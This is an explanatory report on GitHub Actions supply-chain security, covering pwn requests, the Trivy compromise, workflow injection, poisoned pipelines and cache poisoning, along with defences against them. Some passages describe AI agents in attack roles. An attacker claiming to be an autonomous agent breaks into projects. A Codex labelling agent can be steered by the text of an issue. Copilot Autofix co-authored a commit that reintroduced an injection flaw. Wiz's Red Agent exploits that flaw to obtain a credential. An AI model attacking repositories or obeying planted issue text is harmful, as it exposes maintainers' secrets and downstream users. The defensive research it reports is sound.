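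A person still makes the final decision to approve a held run. TechRepublic recommends checking who started the run, what changed in the workflow folder, which permissions the workflow requests and whether it downloads unfamiliar code. It also advises maintainers to agree in advance on who will review held runs, and to pass on unclear cases rather than approve them just to clear the queue.

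## Why did pull_request_target lead to so many break-ins?

GitHub's hold on suspicious runs guards against workflows that an attacker has written, but many break-ins began with a workflow that a project's own maintainers had written with the privileged trigger pull_request_target. If such a workflow runs code from an outsider's pull request, the outsider may be able to steal secrets or alter the project. Security researchers call such a pull request a pwn request ("pwn" is hackers' slang for taking control of something).

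### Why the trigger is safe as designed

In August 2020, GitHub announced that the new pull_request_target trigger behaves in an "almost identical" way to pull_request (quoted in ylemkimon, 2020). The important difference is that a pull_request_target run follows the project's own copy of the workflow file, while a pull_request run follows a copy that an outsider may have edited. GitHub therefore trusts a pull_request_target run as much as one that a collaborator starts by pushing to the repository.

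By default, the design also keeps the outsider's code off the runner, so none of it runs. Most workflows begin with a checkout, a step that uses a GitHub-supplied component to copy a repository's files to the runner. In a pull_request run, this step fetches the merge commit, which includes the outsider's changes, but in a pull_request_target run it fetches the project's default branch, usually the main one, unless the workflow's author specifies otherwise.

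A workflow can still be useful under these conditions. In the example library, it could look up which files a pull request changes, add a "documentation" label and post a comment welcoming a newcomer. It needs write permission to do this, but it doesn't need to run the newcomer's code.

### The line that undoes the design

But maintainers often want the trigger for tests that need a secret, such as tests that download packages from a private registry, one of GitHub's examples. Suppose one of the date library's tests checks its results against a paid calendar service that requires a key. The test works for the two volunteers but fails on every stranger's pull request because GitHub withholds the key. If the volunteers replace pull_request with pull_request_target, the key becomes available and the test passes.

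In these pull_request_target workflows, the checkout step fetched the project's default branch, so the tests didn't cover the stranger's change. GitHub Security Lab's *Preventing pwn requests* describes projects in this state and calls their workflows broken but not vulnerable. A volunteer who notices the problem will naturally add a line telling the checkout step to fetch the pull request instead. The workflow then tests the right code, but it runs that code on a machine with access to the project's credentials.

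The danger comes when the workflow builds or tests the code it has fetched, since fetching alone doesn't run it. A reviewer sees a checkout followed by an ordinary test command, and both are common in safe workflows.

Even if the volunteers give the run the calendar key but not the publishing key, the run still has GitHub's automatic token. If that token has write permission, the stranger's code can use it to change the repository. GitHub Security Lab warned that a workflow of this kind is vulnerable even if it uses no secrets, because the token is in the runner's memory. The checkout component also saves the token to disk by default, where later steps can read it. According to *GitHub Actions is a trap* (2026), an issue about changing that default has been open since 2021.

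*De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes an April 2026 attack on the Python package elementary-data, in which the attacker used a write token to add a malicious file and start a release. The project's own release pipeline then published the compromised package to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. The attacker got in through a workflow that responded to comments, but a pwn request can expose the same kind of token.

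### The Trivy compromise

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua Security, which makes it, also publishes two actions (GitHub's name for reusable workflow components) that install and run Trivy in other projects' CI systems. Those systems often hold secrets, so anyone who could alter Trivy could steal secrets from many other projects.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited what Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) calls a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions environment and extracted a privileged access token. Two security companies, StepSecurity and Snyk (2026), trace the break-in to a pull_request_target workflow that checked out pull requests for static analysis (examining code without running it). *GitHub Actions is a trap* points out that the workflow matched an example GitHub Security Lab had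 published in 2021 as a mistake to avoid.

Trivy's attacker used the name hackerbot-claw and claimed to be an autonomous research agent. The attacker targeted seven large projects within about a week, according to blog.stephane-robert.info's *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot*. StepSecurity dates the attack on Trivy to 28 February, while BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) dates the pwn request to 27 February. With the stolen token, the attacker made the repository private, deleted every release from 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 and uploaded a suspicious file to the marketplace listing for Trivy's code-editor extension.

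Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones remained valid. According to the vulnerability record in NixOS's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once, and replacing them took a few days. During that time, an attacker with one working token could have used it to steal the new secrets as Aqua issued them.

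The theft was worse because the stolen token was a personal access token, which can remain valid long after the job ends. GitHub's automatic token would have expired when the job ended. The stolen token belonged to a service account (an account that programs use) with high privileges, and BoostSecurity thought it highly likely that the attackers used it again in March.

The attackers returned on 19 March. A version tag is a name, such as 0.34.0, that points to a particular commit, and someone with enough access can point it to a different one. At about 17:43 UTC, the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Aqua's main action, trivy-action, to malicious commits. They did the same to all seven tags of the other action, setup-trivy, and used the service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy itself.

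Other projects' workflows referred to the actions by tag, so they fetched the malicious code on their next run even though nobody had edited the workflow files. That code collected credentials and then ran the real scan. The Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* stresses that every affected workflow looked fine. Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38, but its own exposure times list the altered trivy-action as available until 05:40 the next morning.

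There are two explanations for why tag 0.35.0 survived. The GCVE advisory *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* credits a GitHub feature, enabled by the project on 4 March, that stops anyone from changing a published release. Aqua's post-mortem gives the same reason, but it also includes an outside analysis that says the tag already pointed to the commit the attackers were using as their base. Replacing the tag might have drawn attention to the latest release.

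Projects could have protected themselves by pinning the action, which means referring to it by the unique identifier of one commit instead of by a tag. But until April 2025, trivy-action itself referred to setup-trivy by tag, so a project that pinned trivy-action to an older commit could still run a malicious copy of setup-trivy.

On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a service for distributing packaged software, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua concluded that they had regained access after it first contained the attack. It found no sign that they had reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems with separate secrets.

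### The damage downstream

Fiedler and Larson, who work on security at the Python Software Foundation, helped two of the affected projects. After the compromised Trivy exposed an API token, attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and of the Telnyx package. LiteLLM ran Trivy in the same CI system from which it published to PyPI, so the project's security tool had access to what it used to release its software.

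Aqua also reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to spread a worm through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to daily.dev's summary of StepSecurity's analysis, 45 of the 767 public repositories examined had run the malicious code, and five of those had exposed secrets other than GitHub's automatic token. Trent (2026), in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*, cites researchers' estimates that hundreds of thousands of credentials were exposed and reports that police arrested two people in August.

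Projects that hadn't been attacked also had work to do. The Apache Software Foundation found that only a small number of its projects used Trivy's action. According to ASF Infra's *Trivy Security Incident*, it still disabled all actions it had allowed on the grounds that they came from "verified creators", and warned that builds might fail. GitHub's verification showed who had published an action, but it didn't protect users once somebody else controlled the publisher's account.

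In the maintainers' closing statement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised that the team had "failed to adequately protect its supply chain". The maintainers replaced all their credentials, restricted access to the project and made published releases harder to change.

Trivy was the most damaging of several similar cases. In December 2024, attackers compromised the workflows of Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, and used a poisoned build cache to get malicious releases onto PyPI. Fiedler and Larson cite an analysis by William Woodruff that traces the entry point to a pull_request_target workflow. Researchers have also found such weaknesses before attackers could use them. *Dangerous by default* (Chierici, 2025) describes how Sysdig's research team gained access to dozens of open-source projects through insecure workflows and reported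 the problems. The affected organisations included MITRE, which publishes the catalogue of attack techniques, and Splunk, which sells security software.

### What GitHub changed, and when

In August 2021, a year after pull_request_target appeared, GitHub Security Lab warned about pwn requests. It advised projects to use pull_request if they didn't need secrets or write permission, and a two-stage workflow otherwise. As a stopgap, a maintainer could inspect each pull request and add a label such as "safe to test", and the privileged run would start only then. The Lab recommended this only temporarily, because an attacker could push new code after the maintainer added the label but before the run began. A hurried maintainer could also miss something in the review.

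The warning could help only people who read it, and GitHub kept extending the trigger's use. GitHub's *Requiring workflows with rulesets now supports the pull_request_target trigger* (2023) announced that organisations could require a pull_request_target workflow to succeed before anyone merged a change. That requirement is reasonable for a workflow that only checks labels, but the short announcement didn't mention the risk.

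Until late 2025, the trigger used the workflow file from the branch that the pull request proposed to change, and the outsider could choose that branch. A project might fix a flawed workflow on its default branch but leave the flawed version on an old release branch, and attackers had exploited such old versions. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from 8 December the file would always come from the default branch, so maintainers now have to fix a workflow in only one place. In GitHub's public discussion of the change, one participant said he had reported this problem in December 2021 and received $200.

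The change did nothing about a flawed workflow on the default branch itself. The attack on Trivy came less than three months later.

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a new version of its checkout component that addresses the most common mistake. If a pull_request_target run tries to fetch the code of a pull request from a fork, the component blocks the fetch and the workflow fails. The same rule applies to the privileged half of a two-stage workflow. If the volunteers had added their extra line after this release, they would have got an error message.

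The check covers only the checkout component. A workflow can still fetch a stranger's code with other commands or download it from an unrelated repository. The check also doesn't apply to workflows that respond to comments, even though a comment can start a run with the project's secrets. Owners who accept the risk can switch the check off with the setting "allow-unsafe-pr-checkout", a name GitHub chose so that reviewers would notice it. GitHub kept this option because some projects need to fetch a fork's code with elevated access, for example to produce test coverage reports that depend on a private registry.

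GitHub then added the same check to older versions of the component. It had planned this for 16 July, and the newsletter Main Branch reports that it happened on 20 July. Workflows that referred to the component by a general version tag received the change automatically, but those pinned to an exact commit had to upgrade. Aqua had recommended such pinning after the March attack. A version tag can be moved to new code, which was malware in March and a security fix in July, so projects that pin their components also need a routine for updating them.

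The most far-reaching measure is the default block on pull_request_target in public repositories. GitHub scheduled it for 2 November 2026, the date Smith gave in September, but on 2 November announced a delay to 2 December. Until enforcement, GitHub ran the rule in a trial mode that let the workflows continue but recorded which ones it would have stopped.

The block is broader than the checkout check because it stops every workflow that uses this trigger, including harmless ones that only add labels. Owners can restore the trigger with an event policy in GitHub's settings, but adding a dangerous workflow file doesn't turn it back on. GitHub describes this as a central policy that overrides a mistake in any single file.

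The block doesn't cover private repositories, copies of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, or public repositories that already have an applicable event policy. Workflows triggered by comments also continue as before, so neither the block nor the new checkout component would have stopped the attack on elementary-data.

Owners can block more triggers themselves. Fiedler and Larson explain that one policy can cover a whole organisation on GitHub's paid team plans, while on the free plan someone has to set it for each repository. They have been doing this for the Python Software Foundation's organisations. Although they are security specialists with paid time for the task, they couldn't switch everything off at once, and in mid-November Larson was still moving the last few repositories in Python's own organisation away from insecure triggers.

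### Careless authors or an unsafe default?

One argument for blaming workflow authors is that a pull_request_target workflow uses the project's own code by default, and the danger appears only when an author deliberately fetches someone else's. GitHub Security Lab had publicly explained this mistake, with an example, more than four years before the attack on Trivy. GitHub also offers public repositories free code scanning that can find vulnerable workflows. Aqua, which maintains Trivy, is a security company, and its maintainers have accepted responsibility.

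Security companies and the organisation that catalogues attack techniques also made the mistake, and they presumably take more care than the average volunteer, so carelessness doesn't explain the range of people who made it. Fiedler and Larson say the maintainers they write about "weren't careless", since the triggers look harmless and the safe and unsafe versions differ by one line. The manual for zizmor, a program that checks workflows for security problems, calls such triggers "fundamentally dangerous" in its *Audit Rules*. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) counted 7,025 repositories behind PyPI packages that use triggers of this kind, though many of their workflows may be safe.

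Other GitHub rules could give a careful maintainer false confidence. Cloud Posse had long required a maintainer's approval before running workflows on pull requests. Its *Security Update* notes that it is easy to assume this protection covers pull_request_target, which it doesn't. A security researcher found the trigger in a workflow that built previews of the company's documentation, and the company removed it. The company had already removed the pattern from all its other repositories.

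Astral, a company that makes Python tools, blames GitHub Actions for "poor security defaults". The default checkout was safe from the beginning, but the defaults around it were much less safe. GitHub gave the run write permission and secrets even if it only needed to add a label, saved the token to disk, and accepted the dangerous extra line without an error. An author had to remember the warning when writing that line, and so did every later author who copied the workflow.

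GitHub's later measures are the best evidence for the second explanation. The new checkout component compares the code a workflow is set to fetch with the pull request that started the run, and it seems GitHub could have added this check in 2021. GitHub had a reason to hesitate, because a stricter default breaks workflows that people rely on, including some that are safe. But waiting left thousands of maintainers to make the same judgement separately, and a mistake by any one of them could let an attacker in.

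The default explains how the attackers first got into Trivy, but not everything that followed. If Aqua had revoked all its credentials together, the February break-in would probably have ended with some deleted releases and a suspicious extension. A token with fewer privileges or tags that nobody could move would also have limited the harm. Aqua was responsible for revoking the credentials and limiting the token's privileges, but whether tags could be moved depended partly on Aqua's settings and partly on how GitHub lets tags work.

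LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) argues that GitHub's measures will work only if the whole ecosystem adopts them. This is true of the optional policies and of pinned components, which their owners have to upgrade, but less so of the default block, which is meant to protect projects whose maintainers have never heard of pwn requests.

Projects that wanted the trigger for tests are among the most likely to restore it, and they still have the same reason to fetch outsiders' code. They now have to allow the trigger in their settings and, if they use a current version of the checkout component, set an option with "unsafe" in its name. The two volunteers could do both and get their calendar test working again on strangers' pull requests, with the same risk as before. Otherwise, one of them has to read each change before running the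 test with the key, or they have to redesign the test so that the stranger's code and the key are never on the same machine.

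## How does a stranger's text become a command in a workflow?

In a pwn request, a privileged workflow fetches an outsider's code and runs it. In workflow injection, an outsider can sometimes take over a runner without sending any code. The workflow pastes the outsider's text, such as an issue title, into a script, and the runner executes it as a command. GitHub's check on fetching code from forks doesn't prevent this, because GitHub includes the text in the event that starts the run.

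### How the text gets into the script

Suppose the date library's two volunteers want every issue title to begin with the name of a date format. They write a workflow that runs a short script whenever somebody opens an issue. The script runs in the shell, the program that carries out text commands on the runner, and they put a placeholder in it where the issue's title should go.

GitHub's *Script injections* explains that GitHub generates a temporary script file on the runner and replaces each placeholder with its value before the shell starts. The shell therefore receives a single script that doesn't show which characters the volunteers wrote and which came from the person who opened the issue. An ordinary title causes no trouble, but some punctuation has a special meaning in the shell, so a carefully written title can end the piece of text it was inserted into, and the shell then runs the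 rest of the title as a command. Putting quotation marks around the placeholder doesn't help, because a title can contain quotation marks too.

Titles, descriptions and comments are the obvious fields to distrust. Lobacevski (2021), in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, pointed out that email addresses and the name of a pull request's source branch are easier to overlook. The official email format is so permissive that a working address can also be a working command. Branch names can't contain spaces or colons, but they allow enough other punctuation to carry a command. Outsiders are unlikely to control some other values, such as a pull request's number.

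The damage depends on what triggered the run. On an ordinary pull request from a fork, injection gains the attacker little because their code can already run there. Injection is more dangerous when a new issue or comment triggers the run, because the run can have secrets and a write token and can start without a maintainer's approval. The token is short-lived, but Lobacevski warned that an attacker can automate the theft and use the token within a fraction of a second.

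The attack on elementary-data exploited a workflow that pasted the text of comments into a script. An account created two days earlier posted a comment containing a command, and ten minutes later a malicious release was on PyPI.

### Passing the text as a value

The standard fix is to keep the stranger's text out of the script. GitHub's *Secure use* describes two ways to do this. For a script written inside the workflow, the volunteers can store the title in an environment variable, a named value that programs on the runner can look up, and put only the variable's name in the script. GitHub prefers the second way, which is to pass the title as an argument to a separate component, so that it never becomes part of a shell script.

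When the title is in a variable, GitHub generates the same script whatever the title is. The shell works out which parts of the script are commands before it looks up the title, so punctuation in the title can't change those commands. GitHub also suggests putting double quotes around the variable's name in the script. Without them, the shell may split the title at its spaces and pass on several separate words, which can make the program that receives them behave incorrectly.

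Passing the title through a variable closes the path from placeholder to shell completely, because the variable can safely hold any character, whereas a filter would have to anticipate every dangerous one. Parameterised queries protect databases from SQL injection in the same way, though whether language models can have an equivalent is a much harder question. GitHub (2023) simplified the advice to an easily checked rule that scripts should never contain placeholders. The rule also covers JavaScript steps, where the same flaw can occur.

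The fix doesn't affect what other programs do with the value later. Lobacevski found an example in an Atlassian component that copied GitHub comments into Jira, the company's system for tracking tasks and bugs. Workflows passed the comment to the component as an argument, which is normally safe, but the component then processed the comment as a template, in a language that could run code. The component's designers had expected only the workflow's author to write the template, but users who followed the component's mistaken documentation inserted the stranger's comment into it.

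GitHub found a subtler case in the repository of Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line tool for its cloud services. A workflow there stored a pull request's title in a variable, as recommended. Its script then built a message from the title and wrote it to a file that GitHub reads to set variables for later steps. An attacker could therefore write a title that produced a message of several lines, use the extra lines to set other variables, and through them steal secrets from those steps.

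A quick check for titles pasted into scripts would miss the flaws in both workflows. To find flaws like these, someone has to trace the text through the whole workflow.

### Taint tracking

Taint tracking automates that work by reading the workflow without running it. The analysis marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, follows it through each step that copies or transforms it, and raises an alert if the data reaches a sink, a place where a program could treat it as code.

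Suppose the date library has a workflow that lists the files a pull request changes. One step saves the list as its output, and a later step pastes that output into a script. The stranger chose the file names, but the script refers only to the earlier step's output, which looks like the project's own data. Taint tracking traces that output back to the stranger's file names.

Lobacevski described the first injection query in CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws in code, as quite precise but unable to follow data from one workflow step to another. The query also worked only on repositories that contained at least one JavaScript file. GitHub later added proper taint tracking and basic support for reading shell scripts. Its researchers analysed thousands of popular components to find which ones bring in untrusted text, pass it along or run it. They recorded 62 sources, 129 components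 that pass text along and 2,199 sinks, where the text is run.

GitHub's researchers tested the new queries on thousands of open-source projects and reported more than 90 vulnerabilities, some in projects run by Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and GitHub itself. That total includes other kinds of flaw, such as pwn requests. The analysis still depends on its list of components, so it can miss a path through a component that isn't on the list.

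In 2022 and 2023, academic researchers also studied excessive permissions in workflows and applied taint tracking to GitHub Actions. According to Wang and colleagues, existing tools didn't cover what happens when text passes through a language model. They built a tool that treats an agent's prompt as a possible sink and its answer as a possible source. The tool reported 519 potential vulnerabilities in 13,392 workflows, and the team confirmed 496 as exploitable. They prioritized 187 previously unknown cases for disclosure, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of those when the paper came out.

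One example is a simplified version of a workflow from OpenAI's Codex project. An agent reads a new issue and chooses labels for it, and a script then applies the labels. The script receives the agent's answer as data in an environment variable, so the answer can't become a shell command. But the answer still isn't trustworthy, because the person who wrote the issue may have influenced which labels the agent chose.

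### How common the flaw is

The May 2026 survey of PyPI packages found the injection pattern in 21,166 repositories, about 14% of those with workflows, and dangerous triggers in 7,025. Injection was also the root cause in 27 of the 49 security advisories for GitHub Actions in GitHub's database, compared with eight for dangerous triggers.

The 21,166 figure is an upper bound on how many repositories an attacker could exploit through this flaw. The survey used zizmor, which reads workflow files but has no access to a repository's settings. Those settings may make the token read-only or require approval before a workflow can use secrets. Strangers also can't control many of the pasted values. The survey's author narrowed the figure in stages.

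| Condition, added to those above it | Repositories |
|---|---|
| A workflow pastes a value into a script in the risky way | 21,166 |
| An attacker can control the value | 1,396 |
| The trigger, such as a new comment, always has secrets available | 99 |
| The same job has a write token and a stored PyPI credential | 10 |

The last row is probably too strict a measure of which repositories are in danger. elementary-data's attacker needed only a write token, not a publishing credential in the job that ran the comment, so some of the other 89 repositories may also be open to a serious attack.

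The scanner seems reliable. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, tested the same version of zizmor against two people's reading of 200 workflow files. The two readers judged 96.8% of its findings correct, and it caught 99.1% of the weaknesses they identified. This is evidence that zizmor recognises risky patterns, which is easier than working out whether someone could exploit them.

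Ma and colleagues also found that after projects fixed an injection flaw in a workflow on their default branch, 66.4% of the copies on release branches still had it. Strangers can't easily get these old copies to run with secrets available, because GitHub now takes the workflow file from the default branch for issues and comments as well as for pull_request_target. The leftover flaws matter more when maintainers build or publish from those branches.

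A company's exposure can look much worse than a single project's. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow vulnerable to injection or a dangerous trigger. An organisation may have hundreds of workflows, and a single vulnerable one puts it in that group.

### The campaign of 1 September 2026

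Attackers don't need to do this narrowing, because they can post the same text everywhere and see where it runs. On 1 September 2026 somebody posted at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories. The security company Radware discovered the campaign. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's report of Radware's findings.

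The attacker put up the 83 posts in 45 minutes. The targets included Trivy, the Homebrew package manager and GitHub's own documentation. Each post hid a command in an HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out when it displays the page. A maintainer reading the issue in a browser would have seen nothing odd, but a workflow receives the raw text, comment included. The command was meant to collect the runner's environment variables, which often include secrets, and send them to the attacker's server.

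Radware found evidence that the command had run in only two cases, though the real number may be higher. It couldn't tell whether the attacker had gained write access or changed any code. A low success rate would fit the survey, since most workflows with the risky pattern don't paste in anything a stranger can write. An attacker who can try 61 projects in under an hour also has little need for a high success rate.

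The defences based on a contributor's history wouldn't have helped much here. The posts came from 74 accounts, many with a genuine record of software development, and Radware thinks the attacker had probably stolen the accounts. Nobody would have had time to respond to a suspicious post either, because a vulnerable workflow starts within about a second. The researchers recommended giving such workflows as few permissions and secrets as possible, which limits the harm from a flaw that nobody has found yet.

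An earlier campaign had fewer targets but succeeded much more often. Datadog cites StepSecurity's finding that hackerbot-claw, the attacker who broke into Trivy in February, ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. The attacker also targeted Datadog's own repository, but the company's existing controls stopped the attack.

### How a repaired workflow broke again

A later edit can undo the fix. This happened in June 2026 at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses. A workflow in one of its public repositories created a Jira ticket for each new GitHub issue and passed the issue's title safely through an environment variable. Nagli (2026), in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira*, reports that a commit on 18 June removed the variable and made the workflow paste the title straight into the script. The commit listed Copilot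 Autofix, GitHub's AI tool for repairing code, as a co-author.

The new script included commands to neutralise quotation marks in the title, but by the time they ran, the title was already part of the script. The workflow also had a condition meant to exclude one bot, but it checked for the bot's name in a field that exists only for pull requests. Since the workflow ran on issues, the condition was always true, so it did not restrict who could start the workflow.

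Red Agent, an autonomous AI tool built by the security company Wiz, found the flaw within five days and used it to obtain a Jira credential. The credential gave read access to Snowflake's internal records on engineering, security compliance and reported bugs. Wiz told Snowflake on 23 June, and Snowflake restored the safe version and replaced the credential the same day. Snowflake's logs showed no sign that anyone besides Wiz had used the access.

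Nagli blames the AI tool for creating the flaw. The commit's author list supports this but doesn't show how a person and the tool divided the work. Snowflake still accepted the change. GitHub recommends Copilot Autofix for repairing the vulnerabilities that CodeQL finds, so a reviewer might well have scrutinized its suggestion less than a stranger's.

People make the same mistake without AI. Ultralytics patched an injection flaw in August 2024 and reintroduced it ten days after publishing the advisory. A project can guard against this by running a scanner on every change and blocking merges until all warnings are resolved. Warnings don't help if nobody acts on them. Three weeks before the attack on elementary-data, the scanner zizmor had reported three separate problems with the line that let the attacker in, and fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack.

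## How can files and build outputs take over a pipeline?

A CI system is designed to run commands from certain files, so anyone who can change one of those files can choose what the runner does. Taking over a build this way is called poisoned pipeline execution. It differs from workflow injection, in which the system runs a stranger's text as a command by accident.

### Where the name came from

Omer Gil, head of research at Cider Security, introduced the name in a February 2022 blog post. PortSwigger's *Attack vector abuses permissions to force CI pipelines to execute arbitrary commands* reports that some readers wondered whether the idea was new, and whether it mattered much if an attacker first needed permissions on the repository. Travis Biehn, a security consultant, thought Gil had described the attack fairly but called it "an unlikely choice for an attacker".

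Later that year Gil and a colleague included it as CICD-SEC-4 in a list of ten CI security risks published by the non-profit OWASP. In May 2025 MITRE added it to its catalogue of attack techniques as T1677.

Biehn's judgement now looks outdated. MITRE's entry now names several users of the technique, including TeamPCP, the group it links to the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises. But MITRE applies the term more broadly than Gil did. It includes malicious packages that run code when a CI system installs them, and pull requests with malicious branch names, which are a form of workflow injection. The entry is good evidence that attackers target build systems, but weaker evidence of how often they do so by editing a project's build files.

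### Direct, indirect and public attacks

Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* (2023), a later version of Gil's text, describes three forms.

In a direct attack, the attacker edits the workflow file and can use it to request secrets by name. If Jenkins runs on several machines, the attacker may also be able to move the job to a machine with more privileges.

Requiring a review before merging doesn't prevent a direct attack if the CI system runs a branch's workflows as soon as somebody pushes to it. According to Palo Alto Networks, on GitHub's free and team plans anyone who could write to a repository could create a new branch with a workflow that read any secret in the repository or its organisation, without a maintainer looking at it first. Someone who stole one developer's account could therefore read the organisation's secrets as well as the repository's.

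In an indirect attack, the attacker changes something the workflow file calls, such as a build script, a test or the settings of a style checker, rather than the workflow file itself. The altered Maven files that Robert Patrick reported to Jenkins are an example.

Sometimes the command that runs the altered file looks harmless. Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers from written descriptions, has a "plan" command that previews changes without making them, so teams often run it on unreviewed pull requests. But the descriptions can name plug-ins, which Terraform installs and runs during the preview, and a plug-in can run other programs. Palo Alto Networks found that teams commonly give the preview the same cloud credentials as the command that makes the changes, although the preview needs only read access.

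A public attack comes from an outsider, usually through a pull request to an open-source project. "Public" describes the attacker's position, so a public attack is also either direct or indirect. A typical pwn request is public and indirect, because the project's own workflow file builds the outsider's files.

None of these attacks gains much unless the runner can reach something the attacker can't, such as a secret or an internal network.

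### Why protecting the workflow file is not enough

Suppose the date library's volunteers decide that the workflow file must always come from their main branch. The workflow installs the packages the library needs, checks the code's style and runs the tests, including the one that uses the key to the paid calendar service.

A stranger's pull request changes one test but not the workflow file. The runner follows the volunteers' instructions exactly, but those instructions include running the tests, so it runs the code the stranger wrote. If the calendar key is available at that point, that code can read it.

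The volunteers could also take the tests, the style checker's settings and the list of packages from their main branch. Palo Alto Networks calls finding and protecting every such file "a daunting task", and warns that it might not be enough because each file can refer to others. But the volunteers can't do the same for the library's own code, because the run is meant to test the stranger's version. Even unaltered tests would run that code, which could read a key as well as the dates it is supposed to read.

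Protecting the workflow file still limits the damage, because someone who can edit it can request any secret available to the job, while someone who can edit only a test gets whatever the workflow has already loaded when the test starts. If the volunteers keep the publishing key in a separate release workflow, the stranger's test can't request it. They also need to check what else is on the machine, because code in a step that loads no credentials may be able to read tokens available to the whole job.

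Like MITRE, Palo Alto Networks therefore recommends isolated machines without secrets. That protects the calendar key, but the volunteers still can't use the key on a stranger's pull request or post the test results as a comment.

### The two-stage workflow

A two-stage workflow separates running the stranger's code from using the project's permissions. GitHub introduced a trigger for this purpose, workflow_run, alongside pull_request_target. It starts one workflow when another finishes. GitHub Security Lab recommends the following arrangement:

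1. The stranger's pull request starts an ordinary pull_request workflow with a read-only token and no secrets. This workflow builds and tests the code.
2. The workflow saves its results as an artifact, a set of files that GitHub stores after a run, and then ends. The artifact might contain the test results and the pull request's number.
3. The end of that run triggers a workflow_run workflow from the project's default branch, with a write token and access to secrets.
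4. The privileged workflow downloads the artifact, reads the results and posts a comment on the pull request. It doesn't run any of the stranger's code.

The volunteers could split their calendar test into two runs. The unprivileged run would use the stranger's code to read a list of dates and save the code's answers. The privileged run would hold the key, get the correct answers from the calendar service and compare them with the saved ones. The stranger's code and the key would never be on the same machine. This test would find honest mistakes, but a dishonest contributor could save correct answers that the code had not produced.

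GitHub's help pages for CodeQL still present the two workflows as correct usage. The Apache Software Foundation explains to its developers how to split a build safely, but lists workflow_run with pull_request_target among the "really dangerous" options that projects should avoid if possible. The design keeps secrets away from the stranger's code, but Apache is concerned about what the privileged workflow may do with the files it receives.

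### What the privileged run receives

In a later article, GitHub Security Lab calls the transfer of information between the two workflows a "crucial security boundary" and says that everything from the unprivileged side may be dangerous. The stranger's code ran there, and the stranger could also have edited the workflow that produced the artifact. Withholding secrets from that run protects the secrets but doesn't make the run's output more reliable.

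Even a short piece of text from an artifact needs checking. If the privileged workflow pastes it into a script, the project again has a workflow injection flaw, this time through a file. The Lab's example converts the pull request's number to a numeric value before using it, so other text can't run as a command.

This check confirms only that the value is a number. It could still be the number of someone else's pull request, which would put the project's comment in the wrong place. A stranger can also fake test results by editing the unprivileged workflow so that it skips the tests and finishes successfully. The privileged workflow may then post a comment saying that everything passed. If the maintainers merge the change because of that comment, the stranger has misled them without stealing a secret.

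When the privileged workflow unpacks an artifact, a file in it can overwrite a project file with the same name. Apache tells its developers to unpack artifacts into a separate directory before fetching the trusted code. The separate directory also prevents a problem with Python, which may load a file from the current directory in place of a standard tool with the same name.

A program built from a stranger's code still does what the stranger wrote it to do, so the privileged workflow must not run it. GitHub's check on fetching code from forks doesn't catch the compiled program, because it comes from the project's own storage.

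Some maintainers also misjudged who could start the privileged workflow. They set it to run after their release workflow and assumed this was safe because outsiders couldn't publish a release. GitHub Security Lab explains that a pull request can change the release workflow's trigger so that the release workflow runs for the pull request itself. When that restricted run finishes, GitHub starts the privileged workflow.

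The Lab found several projects, including ones from Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare, that relied on checking who owned the repository. A workflow_run workflow always runs in the project's own repository, so the check always passes. Checking which event started the earlier run is more useful, because a workflow meant only for releases can then stop if that event was a pull request. A workflow that comments on strangers' pull requests has to run after them, so it must check the contents of the artifact instead.

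The same Lab recommends the two-stage design and reports these failures. Its advice is consistent, because separating the two runs protects a pipeline only to the extent that whatever passes between them is checked. The need to check an artifact is at least easy to see, since somebody had to write the step that downloads it. Runs can also exchange files through a cache, which maintainers are much less likely to think of as a connection between them.

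### How a shared cache carried an attack

A new virtual machine has none of the packages a project needs, and downloading them for every run is slow. A cache keeps copies of files that rarely change so that later runs can reuse them. *Dependency caching* explains that GitHub shares caches according to a run's branch or tag, regardless of the workflow. A test workflow and a release workflow on the same branch can therefore use the same stored packages.

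GitHub does not sign or verify the contents of a cache, according to its *cache action usage*. A run restores the files as they are and may then execute some of them. If an attacker has put a malicious file in the cache, a privileged workflow can run it without fetching anything from a fork or downloading an artifact. Security researchers call this cache poisoning.

For an ordinary pull request, GitHub limits the danger by restricting which runs can reuse its cache. The run can read caches from the branch the pull request would change, but GitHub stores anything the run saves under that pull request, so only later runs of the same pull request can restore it. A stranger can therefore poison the cache for their own tests but not for the project's releases.

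Until June 2026, pull_request_target didn't have this protection. Its runs work in the context of the default branch, so they could save files to that branch's cache. GitHub Security Lab warned that even if a maintainer removed all of a workflow's token permissions, the workflow could still poison the cache if it ran a stranger's code. The run would have no authority over the repository, but it could affect later runs through the files it saved.

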